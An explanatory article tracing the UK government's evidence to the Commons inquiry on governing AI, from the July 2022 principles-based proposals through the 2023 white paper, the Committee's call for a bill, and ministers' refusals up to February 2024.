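# The UK government's evidence to the Commons inquiry on governing AI, and what came of it

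## The inquiry opens and the government submits its evidence, 2022

Between October 2022 and May 2024, a committee of MPs in the UK's House of Commons investigated how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers favoured a principles-based approach, in which existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines, would each apply a set of broad principles within their own sectors. They argued that the UK did not yet need a new AI law. The European Union, by contrast, was pursuing a single AI Act for its whole market. In an interim report in August 2023, the MPs still asked the government for a bill. They published their final report in May 2024, and the question was unresolved when a general election brought in a Labour government weeks later.

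The government also sent the inquiry a written submission. Two older departments sent it, before the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) existed. People often credit it to DSIT, which took over AI policy in 2023.

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs whom the House of Commons appoints to scrutinise one area of government. The committee that held this inquiry covers science policy. It was called the Science and Technology Committee when the inquiry began and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee by the time it reported. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), lists eleven members: six Conservatives, including the chair, Greg Clark, four Labour MPs and one from the Scottish National Party.

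Such a committee chooses a subject, publishes questions and invites anyone to answer them in writing. It then calls some people to testify and usually publishes a report at the end, as Whittaker noted at the launch in *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry*. Members can draw on the written answers when they question witnesses. The Committee also publishes each submission under a reference number and cites that number in its reports, so readers can check a claim against its source. Ministers answer the report in a formal document, the government response, and may reject every recommendation. The Committee cannot change the law or instruct a department, and in practice a bill on a subject of this size needs the government's support to pass.

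### The call for evidence

The Committee announced its inquiry on 20 October 2022, a few hours before Liz Truss resigned as Conservative leader, according to UKAuthority's *Impact of AI on the public sector select committee inquiry launched*. The government had promised a white paper setting out its proposed AI policy by the end of that year, and the MPs planned to examine it. In a statement carried by Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* (2022), Clark questioned whether the existing regulatory system was suited to a world where machines increasingly make decisions that affect people.

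Lewis Silkin's *House of Commons Select Committee seeks evidence on AI regulation* (2022) reproduced the Committee's questions. The Committee asked how well current governance of AI worked, including for research, and how AI could become more transparent and explainable to the public. It asked how public bodies and companies should review decisions that involve AI, and whether people had adequate ways to challenge them. It also asked which body or bodies should oversee AI, whether the legal framework was fit for purpose, and what the UK could learn from other countries. Its question about whether the UK needed more legislation or better guidance was central to the later dispute.

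UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* gives the deadline for evidence as 25 November 2022, which left contributors about five weeks. The white paper did not appear until March 2023, so anyone who met the deadline was writing about the government's earlier, sketchier proposals of July 2022. BCS, the professional body for information technology, explained that it had drawn its evidence from its reply to the government's consultation on those proposals (BCS, 2022).

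The interim report lists 103 pieces of written evidence. Contributors included Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, Rolls-Royce, the drug company GSK and the driverless-car firm Wayve. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the actors' union Equity, Liberty, Big Brother Watch, dozens of academics and a group called Pupils 2 Parliament also submitted evidence. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, made its own submission, and four health bodies made a joint one.

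Some contributors wanted more law than the government was offering. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry* (2022) asked for better guidance and for new legislation to clarify points that existing law left uncertain. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, co-wrote a submission on extreme risks. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* recommended a wider set of institutions to spot gaps in regulation, and suggested that cross-sector rules to prevent harm before it occurred might be needed. This went further than leaving each regulator to deal with risks as they appeared in its own field.

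Disagreements on other questions were narrower and more practical. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the Committee that explainable systems would help public trust. But clinicians and researchers in Birmingham argued that much of medicine is already hard to explain, and that a tool with good evidence of safety and effectiveness should not have to meet an absolute test of explainability. The TUC pointed out that developers, buyers and users all influence a system, which makes it difficult to establish who is responsible for discrimination. DeepMind accepted that responsibility should be shared along the supply chain, and wanted it divided according to where harm was most likely to arise and what each firm could practically do.

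### The government's submission, GAI0107

The government's submission is entry 34 on the list, numbered GAI0107. The Committee credits it jointly to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), and lists nothing from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

The list gives no dates, but the evidence numbers allow a rough estimate of when GAI0107 was submitted. The Institution of Engineering and Technology dated its comments, GAI0021, 24 November 2022, and BCS submitted GAI0022 the next day. GAI0107 comes 85 places later, so it probably reached the Committee on the day of the deadline or soon after. The estimate is only rough because an evidence-processing system generates the numbers. GAI0107 was a joint submission from BEIS and DCMS, so it must predate February 2023, when the government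 abolished BEIS and took "Digital" out of DCMS's title. It therefore cannot have defended the white paper, which DSIT published on 29 March 2023.

An entry in a list of evidence shows who wrote to the Committee but not what they argued. The two departments' submission, GAI0107, may well have closely followed the policy paper that DCMS had published in July, but it cannot be assumed to be the same text, because Commons committees discourage contributors from sending in published work. According to the UK Parliament page for a later inquiry, into the government's own use of AI, the committee could not accept material published elsewhere. The July paper's arguments are evidence of government policy in 2022 and should be attributed to that paper.

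### What the government had proposed in July 2022

Ministers presented the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's paper *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* to Parliament on 18 July 2022 as CP 728. Nadine Dorries, then Secretary of State, wrote in the foreword that regulation should be "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking" and invited comments before the white paper.

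The Committee would first ask how well current governance worked, and DCMS had already conceded several problems with it. No UK statute was explicitly about AI. Older laws covered parts of it. Data protection law, for example, has rules on automated decisions, and equality law applies where a system discriminates. Businesses found it hard to tell which rules applied to them, especially small firms without lawyers. Several regulators sometimes oversaw the same use of AI for the same reason. Their powers also differed. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine an organisation that breaks data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaks equality law. The department also accepted that some risks might already lack adequate cover, including decisions that nobody can explain and convincing fake video.

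DCMS did not think this meant the UK needed an AI statute. It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose dangers depend mostly on where people use it. It concluded that the government should regulate uses of AI, and that the regulator who already knew a field was the best judge of risk there. It wanted regulators to concentrate on real and identifiable risks and leave hypothetical or low ones alone.

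DCMS declined to fix a definition of AI for the same reason, and it rejected two alternatives to its approach. The first was the relatively fixed definition in the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, which grew out of the product safety rules of the EU's single market. DCMS granted that this definition could help to harmonise rules across many countries, but thought that it failed to capture the full range of AI's applications and their implications for regulation, and that this lack of detail could hinder innovation. The second alternative was to set no boundary and let each regulator decide what counted as AI. Companies and the public would then have had no consistent idea of what the rules covered, and the courts might have ended up defining AI case by case, perhaps differently in each sector.

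DCMS chose a middle course, in which the government would describe two core characteristics of AI and regulators would write more detailed definitions for their own sectors. The first is adaptiveness. A system that has learnt from data follows patterns that people often cannot discern, so its reasoning may be hard to explain and it may repeat faults in the data. The second is autonomy. A system may act without anyone's express intent or continuing control, which raises the question of who is responsible. A self-driving car has both characteristics, since it learns from driving data and steers itself.

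The objection to the EU's method went further than definitions. DCMS also argued against any single framework with a central list of risks and remedies, and in a footnote referred readers to the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on AI regulation in Europe. Two applications can look alike and carry very different risks in different settings, the argument ran, so a common list would over-regulate some of them; and a fixed list would soon go out of date. The department acknowledged the price, which was less uniformity. To limit it, DCMS proposed six principles for all regulators, building on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries:

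- AI should be safe. Every regulator would consider how likely AI was to endanger people in its sector, and keep its demands in proportion to the actual risk, comparable with those on work done without AI.
- AI should be technically secure and do reliably what its makers claim in normal use, and the data behind it should be relevant and representative.
- It should be transparent and explainable to an appropriate degree. A regulator might ask for information about a system's purpose, data or logic, and in some high-risk settings might forbid unexplainable decisions altogether. The department's example was a tribunal, where a person has the right to challenge the logic of an accusation.
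- It should be fair, with each regulator deciding what fairness means in its field and where it matters.
- An identifiable person or company must always be accountable, and legally liable, for what a system does.
- People should have a route to redress and be able to contest an outcome that affects them, subject to context and proportionality.

The last of these bears on the Committee's question about challenging decisions, but DCMS qualified it. The principles were not meant to create an extensive new set of individual rights, and the department expected regulators to secure a means of challenge only in "relevant regulated situations". That wording offers little to a person badly affected by an AI system in a setting that no regulator oversees.

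DCMS wanted the principles to be non-statutory at first, meaning that the government would ask regulators to apply them but would not place a legal duty on them to do so. It said this would let ministers monitor how the principles worked and revise them quickly as the technology changed. It also wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before stricter ones. So three months before the Committee asked whether the UK needed legislation or guidance, the government favoured starting with guidance. It saw no need for legislation at that stage but would not rule it out, in case regulators turned out to need it.

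That reservation mattered because the scheme depended on the regulators, and DCMS was frank about their weaknesses. Principles without legal force can guide a regulator that has the necessary powers and staff, but they cannot provide either. Many regulators had enough flexibility in their powers to put the principles into practice, "but not all". Some had invested in AI expertise, while others lacked the necessary skills, and the department suggested shared pools of specialists and secondments from industry and universities. DCMS had also yet to decide what coordination was needed beyond the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct work together.

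The paper illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical start-up that has built a customer-service product on a large language model, a system that generates text from a short prompt. The company wants to sell legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but holds back because it cannot tell what compliance would cost. DCMS answered that the relevant regulators would issue joint or at least coordinated guidance, and the company would build their requirements into its plans. The principles-based approach is most attractive in a case like this, but also hardest for regulators to carry out, since several of them are responsible for one product built on one model. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the month the Committee's call for evidence closed, and real products of this sort soon followed.

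### DSIT takes over

In February 2023 Rishi Sunak's government broke up BEIS. Dods Political Intelligence's *Bye bye BEIS hello DESNZ DSIT and DBT* (2024) names the three departments that replaced it: DESNZ for energy, DSIT for science and technology, and DBT for trade. DSIT also took over digital policy from DCMS, and with it the Office for AI.

The Office for AI, a small unit, had belonged to both the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and DCMS. The three replied jointly for the government to a House of Lords committee on AI in BEIS's *AI in the UK* (2018). By March 2023 the Office had moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the title page of DSIT's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, names both. The Office and the policy it was responsible for had moved while the inquiry was still under way, which probably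 explains why so many people also attribute GAI0107 to DSIT.

DSIT gave its own evidence in person much later, after it had published a white paper. Emran Mian, one of its directors general, appeared before the Committee on 8 November 2023, and the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, followed on 13 December with Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official.

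## The March 2023 white paper and the case for principles without a new law

DSIT published its white paper on 29 March 2023, two months into the Committee's hearings. The paper kept the core of the July 2022 proposals, including the plan to start without a new law. More than 130 organisations and individuals had commented on those proposals. Many wanted more coordination, and some wanted firmer enforcement. In response, DSIT planned a larger role for central government and said it expected to place a legal duty on regulators later. It consulted on the white paper until 21 June.

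### How the scheme would work

DSIT merged July's separate principles on safety and security, which left five:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the right people should know when and why an organisation is using AI, and should be able to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
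- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, with clear lines of accountability.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The white paper softened the accountability principle. In July 2022 the government had wanted an identifiable person or company to be legally liable for what an AI system does. In March 2023 DSIT thought it was too soon to decide how liability should be divided along a supply chain, and left the existing law unchanged.

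Each regulator would decide which principles mattered in its sector, apply them through the laws it already enforced, and publish guidance on how firms could comply. Where several regulators covered the same use of AI, DSIT wanted them to write guidance together. The department gave them wide discretion, partly because the principles can conflict. For example, a firm may need sensitive personal data about the people its system affects to check whether the system is fair.

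Central government would perform some functions on behalf of all the regulators, and DSIT's summary lists six. Officials would monitor whether the scheme worked, assess AI risks across the economy, and look ahead for new developments and gaps in regulation. They would support testbeds and "sandboxes", where regulators help firms bring new products to market. They would educate businesses and the public, and try to keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules. A fuller list later in the white paper adds a seventh, helping regulators to apply the principles consistently, which included finding out where a regulator's remit, powers or skills fell short. DSIT ruled out a new AI regulator. It would run the functions from within government at first and consider an independent body later.

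The last part of the scheme was a duty on regulators, but not companies, to have due regard to the principles. DSIT expected to ask Parliament to create this duty after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the scheme worked without it. Under the duty, a regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action.

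DSIT set itself this timetable:

| Time after publication | Main plans |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 months (late September 2023) | Answer the consultation; issue the principles and initial guidance to regulators; publish a roadmap for the central functions; study whether key regulators could carry out the scheme |
| 6 to 12 months (late March 2024) | Agree partners for the first central functions; encourage key regulators to publish guidance; propose ways to measure the scheme, with any thresholds for further intervention |
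| 12 months or more | Deliver a first version of every central function; publish a draft register of AI risks and a first evaluation of the scheme |

The evaluation was to cover whether the scheme needed legislation, so the main evidence for or against the duty would not be available before spring 2024. Ministers could legislate sooner, but without the assessment they had said they wanted.

### An example: software that shortlists job applicants

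DSIT illustrated the scheme with a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired.

Existing law covers much of this. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, whether or not a computer is involved. Data protection law requires the company to process applicants' data fairly, and has rules on decisions that a machine makes alone. The Equality and Human Rights Commission is responsible for the Equality Act, and the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection law. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate also has an interest, because the company is a recruitment business.

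Under the scheme, the government would support and encourage these bodies to issue joint guidance. The guidance could cover what information the company should provide about its software, how to carry out due diligence or an impact assessment, how to look for and correct bias, and how to let candidates contest a result. It could also refer to technical standards on transparency and bias. The company would then have one document to follow, rather than possibly having to piece together the views of three regulators.

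A rejected applicant would gain less. If the company followed the guidance, she might learn that software had sifted her application and who to complain to. But DSIT stated that its non-statutory approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage, so she would have to bring any legal claim under existing law. The guidance also would not let the Equality and Human Rights Commission fine the company, and the regulators did not have to write it, since the principles had no legal force. The example is a good argument for coordination, but it depends on three busy organisations choosing to cooperate.

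### What industry supported

Google and Microsoft favoured the government's direction, though they gave their evidence before the white paper came out. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records their testimony on 22 February. Jen Gennai of Google wanted principles that left room for innovation but set guardrails. Hugh Milward of Microsoft thought the UK was probably taking the most progressive steps anywhere, and offered the EU as an example of what to avoid. Adrian Joseph of BT called the government's sector-by-sector plans the right model "for now", although he thought parts of the EU's approach worth studying. Joseph and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall both sat on the AI Council, which advised the government. Hall told the same hearing that the white paper was due the next month and that she had not seen it.

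These witnesses could therefore endorse only the direction that ministers had set in July 2022. They also mostly compared principles with detailed rules like the EU's, and said little about whether the principles should have legal force. Parliament could oblige regulators to consider the same five principles without copying the EU's rules. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, came close to this point when she suggested that self-regulation had failed with social media. Milward replied that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than AI itself, which left open whether companies or regulators should enforce the rules. Allowing for the companies' interest in light rules, the industry evidence is good support for a principles-based approach but weak support for keeping that approach out of law.

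### Speed and adaptability

DSIT repeated the July argument that a statute would make it harder to respond quickly as AI changed. It wanted to learn from experience first. It cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, which had warned that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, told another Commons committee in July 2023 that the early stages of making AI safe might not need legislation, according to the Committee's interim report.

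Milward gave the Science and Technology Committee the best precedent for principles that last. He said the principles from the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry into human embryology still applied to science nobody had foreseen at the time. The precedent is awkward for DSIT, though, because Parliament followed the inquiry with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which set up a dedicated regulator with licensing powers. It shows that broad principles can cope with fast-moving science when they are part of a statute.

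Guidance is easier to revise than an act, which is an advantage for many uses of AI. If a regulator's advice on recruitment software turns out badly, it can issue better advice the following year. Waiting for experience is much riskier when the first failure could be catastrophic. For this reason, Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, argued for preventive rules in November 2022 in response to the July proposals. The Committee reported that their scenarios included new biological or chemical weapons and the weakening of nuclear deterrence. DSIT's white paper partly addressed their concern by proposing a central risk function that would monitor biosecurity and existential risks, but officials who spotted such a danger would have no new power to stop it.

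Competition may also weaken voluntary restraint. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, warned MPs in January 2023 that big technology firms were willing to drop safeguards to keep up with rivals, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*.

### What regulators knew and what they lacked

DSIT still based its case for using existing regulators on their knowledge of their sectors. A chatbot that handles queries for a clothes shop does not need the same rules as one used in medical diagnosis. Even in critical infrastructure, some uses of AI, such as spotting scratches on machinery, carry little risk. DSIT thought a new AI regulator would add confusion and would probably conflict with the experts already in place.

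Witnesses largely accepted this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, testified on 24 May 2023, after the white paper was published. The Committee reported that he saw many advantages in fitting regulation to its context but thought the main challenge would be putting the principles into practice. He also argued that investing in regulators' capability would be worthwhile because the public needed to be able to trust the technology.

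DSIT had already conceded that some regulators had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise", and that this risked inconsistent enforcement. Its research found potential gaps in many regulators' technical knowledge, and in their understanding of how several sets of rules can apply to one use of AI and of how AI was changing the markets they oversaw. Even the better-equipped regulators were still learning. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, told the Science and Technology Committee in February that regulators such as Ofcom and the competition authority were still working out what technical skills they needed. DSIT returned to July's idea of a shared pool of experts, suggested more cooperation between regulators as an alternative, and asked for views on the pool. In the meantime it would help regulators to apply the principles with "the powers and resources available to them".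 That is a weak answer, because the sector knowledge DSIT relied on is of limited use to a regulator that does not understand the software.

Several contributors thought coordination needed more structure. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 25 January, Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade body, proposed formal arrangements such as an expanded Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the existing group of four regulators. RELX, an information company, had argued in its written evidence that every regulator likely to issue rules on AI should work through the forum. Both were commenting on the earlier proposals, and DSIT's central functions partly addressed their concern. DSIT agreed that the forum had not been designed to do everything the new scheme required.

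Coordination cannot help where no regulator has the necessary remit. DSIT gave the example of self-driving cars. Road safety law works by licensing human drivers, and regulators could not fix that by themselves. Large language models posed a broader version of the problem. DSIT accepted that they were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. It still judged specific action premature, but raised the idea of monitoring the computing power that developers used for training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. The case for relying on sector regulators was weakest for these models, since a developer can sell one model to customers in every sector.

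### The burden on firms

DSIT feared that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements would hold back innovation, especially at small firms. Almost 90% of businesses in the UK's AI sector were small or tiny, and few could afford a large compliance department. For this reason, industry had strongly supported starting without a new law.

But DSIT had also heard from industry that the existing patchwork of law was itself a burden. In another of its illustrations, a fictional insurer delays a pricing system because it cannot tell which rules apply. Either joint guidance or clearer law might solve that problem, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology had asked for both in its November 2022 response to the July proposals. Many respondents also expected exporters to follow whichever country's rules were strictest, in which case lighter rules at home would save them little.

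The burden argument is most persuasive against a detailed code for companies and much less so against the due regard duty, which would have applied only to regulators. The duty might in time have led regulators to demand more of firms, but DSIT itself expected it to preserve regulators' discretion and some of the scheme's flexibility.

### Enforcement

Some respondents to the July 2022 consultation worried that nobody could enforce non-statutory principles, and a few wanted the government to say what would trigger a change of course. Some regulators said they lacked a legal basis even to consider the principles. In response, DSIT offered the due regard duty and promised to work out any triggers later, as part of its monitoring plans.

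The duty would have dealt directly with the regulators' complaint by giving them a clear mandate. It would have done less about the gaps in their powers, because a duty to consider fairness does not include the power to fine anyone. It would also have left open who is liable when AI causes harm. The Committee noted that the Ada Lovelace Institute, in written evidence that predates the white paper, had argued that developers, providers and users should all carry obligations. DSIT planned to consult lawyers and technical experts on liability, and said it would consider changing the law if the existing rules proved unfair or ineffective.

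## The Committee asks for a bill and DSIT declines, August 2023 to February 2024

DSIT's consultation on the white paper closed in June 2023. On 31 August, while officials were still working through the replies, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report. The MPs accepted much of the department's scheme. They welcomed the white paper as a first attempt at a complex task, and thought it sensible to start with existing regulators because a new one would take time to set up. But they warned that the white paper's approach already risked falling behind the technology, and that the government might need stronger central coordination than DSIT had planned.

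The Committee asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the session of Parliament that would begin in November. It also asked for a regulatory gap analysis, a review of whether regulators had the money, staff and legal powers to apply the white paper's principles. DSIT had already promised to study whether key regulators could carry out its scheme, but the Committee wanted the review to consider explicitly whether any regulator needed new powers.

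### The twelve challenges

The Committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance and asked the government how it would address each. They were bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to computing power, "black box" systems whose results cannot be explained, open-source code, copyright, liability, employment, international coordination and existential risk. Some, such as employment and computing power, are largely matters of spending and planning, but others are directly relevant to whether existing law was enough.

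In its discussion of privacy, the Committee examined how the police use facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police reported six live deployments in 2023, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. The National Physical Laboratory had tested the software and found it began to show bias against black people when operators set a low threshold for declaring a match. Tony Mansfield, a scientist there, believed the police had not been using such settings, but Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, cited documents from 2017 and 2018 that showed the police had used them.

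Acts on human rights, data protection and equality already applied to this technology, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told MPs that, without a comprehensive regulatory framework, nobody could guarantee that police systems would be reasonably accurate. The disagreement was about whether anyone could use the existing acts to enforce a standard of accuracy. A gap analysis could answer that question, but a duty on regulators to consider some principles would not have done so.

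The Intellectual Property Office was drawing up a voluntary code on AI firms' use of copyright works, and the government had already said it might legislate if the firms and rights holders could not agree or if firms did not adopt the code. The white paper set no similar conditions for legislating on its own principles. Liability was even harder to leave to guidance, because a regulator's advice cannot change who must pay when a system causes harm.

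Misrepresentation was the most urgent of the challenges because a general election was approaching. AI could produce a plausible recording of a politician saying something they had never said. The Committee did not name a regulator to deal with this, and members later asked DSIT to name one.

The Committee was more guarded about existential risk. It noted that experts disagreed about whether AI could threaten human life on a large scale, and concluded that governance should protect national security if the threat was possible. It doubted that anyone could enforce the pause in development that some observers wanted. It took AI company leaders' calls for regulation seriously, but observed that leading firms sometimes use regulation to keep out competitors.

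### Why the Committee wanted a bill that autumn

A government announces its planned bills for each session in the King's Speech, and the next was due in November 2023. The Committee expected the new session to be the last before the election. If it didn't include an AI bill, a new government would need time to pass one, so the MPs thought a law unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then the EU's AI Act might have become the default standard and be hard to displace. The MPs also had in mind that Parliament was still debating the Online Safety Bill in 2023, after two decades of rapid growth in social media.

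DSIT expected to place a due regard duty on regulators at some point, and the Committee reasoned that this alone justified a short bill. The argument was strong because if ministers waited for the evaluation of the trial period, due in March 2024 at the earliest, they would have little time to draft and pass a bill before an election. The trial period was therefore likely to delay the duty until the next Parliament, although DSIT had not said so in the white paper.

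The argument about the EU was weaker. A duty on British regulators to consider five principles would give other countries little to copy, and a company selling in both markets would have to follow the EU's rules anyway. A British rival to the AI Act would have needed to specify much more about what companies must do. The Committee did not propose such rules, but asked the government what work it had done on a bill's possible contents.

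### DSIT's official gives evidence, 8 November 2023

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. Clark responded the next day in the Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), repeating that the session was the last chance to pass significant legislation before the election. That day, Emran Mian of DSIT appeared before the Committee with Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Clifford had just represented the Prime Minister at the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of 28 countries at Bletchley Park.

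Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked why DSIT thought a bill unnecessary. According to the Committee's transcript, Mian replied that the department had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers to deal with AI. His main example was the Information Commissioner, who had explained how data protection law applied to AI and had already taken at least two significant enforcement actions. Mian said DSIT would reconsider if regulators reported a gap. Crouch doubted that the medicines regulator had the capacity for the work. Mian treated skills as a separate problem, which DSIT would have to work hard on with or without a new law.

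Mian had said that, in the department's assessment, the Information Commissioner's Office needed no additional powers. Clark asked for a copy of that assessment. Mian hesitated, saying that he did not want to duplicate what the Office had published, but agreed that DSIT could cover the point in its consultation response or in a letter.

Clark also asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes, convincing AI forgeries of real people, from disrupting an election. Mian could not say, but said DSIT was considering the question for its response to the consultation. This weakened Mian's case against a bill. A lack of evidence that regulators need new powers supports that case only if someone has looked for the evidence, and DSIT did not yet have an answer on one of the most obvious cases.

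More generally, Clark thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if AI required no change to any of the regulators' powers, which Parliament had granted at different times and for different purposes. Mian answered that the law had been changing. The Online Safety Act had just given Ofcom new powers, and bills on digital markets and data protection were before Parliament. Clark thought this proved his point. Ofcom and the competition authority were getting new powers because a suitable bill had come along, and other regulators might need them just as much. Mian called the decision on whether to legislate further "really finely balanced".

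Clifford defended the government's position better, arguing that, apart from the most powerful general-purpose models, AI mostly makes familiar harms easier to commit and more common. A medicine has to be safe and effective whether a person or a machine designed it, so the medicines regulator may need new skills and more people but not new powers. He assumed the same was true of faked pictures of politicians, though he admitted he knew nothing about the Electoral Commission. Clark accepted that regulators might have the powers they needed, but said the Committee wanted the government to check.

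The government was relying on voluntary cooperation from the developers of the most powerful models. Nine developers had agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford confirmed that the agreement was not binding and that in theory they could withdraw the next day. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, when it had no significant competitor, and he expected much more commercial pressure to release the next version early. The agreement was a large step forward, as he said, but the pressure he described is also a good argument for making such testing compulsory.

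Members also worried that the UK was falling behind the United States. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the previous week, and Clark read from a draft memorandum that would make every federal agency appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. The memorandum covered uses such as facial matching, asylum decisions and tenant screening. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to record how they used algorithms, but Clark said it had produced only six reports in over a year. Mian replied that regulators such as the Information Commissioner were acting without government instructions, so DSIT was not certain that it needed to issue any. The American example supported Clark's call for faster action, but it was a weaker argument for a bill, since the White House had used executive powers without waiting for Congress.

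### The government response and Donelan's evidence

The government published its formal response (HC 248) to the interim report on 16 November 2023. According to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government agreed with all twelve challenges but did not want to rush to legislate. It wanted to learn more about AI's capabilities and risks first, and expected the summit, its new AI Safety Institute and its work with leading developers to provide the evidence.

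The response also attributed many of the challenges, including bias, liability and copyright, at least partly to foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. DSIT had already conceded that no single regulator was likely to cover these models.

On coordination, the government was setting up a central function within DSIT to monitor AI risks, as *AI Governance Update*, by the law firm Bristows, explains. The government promised to update its plans when it answered the white paper consultation, before the end of the year. Bristows complained that much of the response repeated earlier announcements.

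Clark wrote to Donelan, the Secretary of State, about AI governance on 10 November, and she replied on 24 November, according to UK Parliament. Members still had questions about the bill and the gap analysis when she appeared before the Committee on 13 December with Sarah Munby, her department's most senior official.

Donelan confirmed that there would be no AI bill in that session, but the Committee's transcript shows that she gave a different reason from Mian's. He had said that DSIT saw no evidence that a bill was needed. She said that every country would have to legislate eventually, but that a bill took about a year to pass and the next generation of models was due within six months. She said that the government could act faster by building a team to test the models, and that the EU's equivalent would not be fully working for two or three years.

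Clark asked how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation if it only required regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles. Donelan said that regulators already had to obey the law and that the principles would make their work more consistent. When he asked again what the problem with the duty would be, she answered that it was only one part of what an AI law might cover, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate for that part alone.

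Neither answer identified any harm that the duty would do. Donelan's reasons for delay justified caution about a broad AI law, whose contents would depend on risks nobody yet understood well. They did not apply to the narrow duty, because DSIT had already written the principles and regulators would have kept their discretion over how to apply them. Clark reminded her that the white paper had anticipated such legislation, and she replied that it had not promised this within the current Parliament. He then quoted its wording, "when parliamentary time allows", and she agreed that this was the wording.

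Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member who had been on the Committee when it published the interim report, disagreed with Clark. He told Donelan he was pleased that the King's Speech included no AI bill. Everyone was calling for legislation, he said, but nobody could tell him what it should contain. That was a fair criticism of the wider debate, and to some extent of the Committee's report, which had specified little beyond the due regard duty.

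Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether DSIT had begun the gap analysis. Donelan said it was part of the department's regular contact with regulators, and later admitted that DSIT had not done it as formally as the Committee wanted. She argued that AI was changing so quickly that a single review might be out of date within months. Munby added that officials were systematically asking all the regulators about their capabilities and powers. She said some regulators had concluded, as they gained expertise, that they did not need powers they had originally wanted. Much existing law already required outcomes such as fair treatment, so she thought regulators mostly needed to explain how to comply when AI was involved.

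Munby's account was the best evidence DSIT gave for its position, because it described what regulators had told officials, but the Committee could not test it. Clark suggested that DSIT share the analysis and keep it updated, which would have met Donelan's objection. Munby said only that it might at some point be appropriate to share more details.

The Committee returned to the Electoral Commission's powers when Chris Clarkson, a Conservative, asked whether the commission needed more to deal with AI in the coming election. Donelan said it already had a great deal of power and that a task force under the Security Minister would examine the rules. She expected "robust mechanisms" to be in place by the general election. Katherine Fletcher, another Conservative, asked whether the government could try some of these at the local elections in May, but Donelan could not give a timetable because another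 department was in charge. Five weeks after Mian's hearing, DSIT still had not told the Committee whether the commission's powers were sufficient.

Clark also returned to the influence of large companies. Donelan had cited the leading developers' willingness to publish their safety policies as proof of good faith. Clark replied that they would naturally say such things, since firms that are ahead tend to stop others from following. Donelan said that DSIT also consulted small firms and civil society groups, and that its safety measures were for companies at the frontier and would not stop others from reaching it. She had no settled policy on whether powerful models should be open source, which the Committee had listed among its challenges, but she thought the answer should depend on what a model could do.

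### The consultation response, 6 February 2024

DSIT missed its target of answering the white paper consultation in 2023 and published its response on 6 February 2024. That afternoon Donelan and Mian appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024), which held a separate inquiry into large language models. The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) answers the Lords committee's report, but is easily mistaken for one of the replies to the Commons.

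DSIT kept its principles non-statutory and repeated the white paper's arguments about speed and the burden on firms. Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024) quotes the government's claim that its approach would make the UK "more agile than competitor nations". The government feared that quick fixes in law would soon become outdated or ineffective. It left the due regard duty under review.

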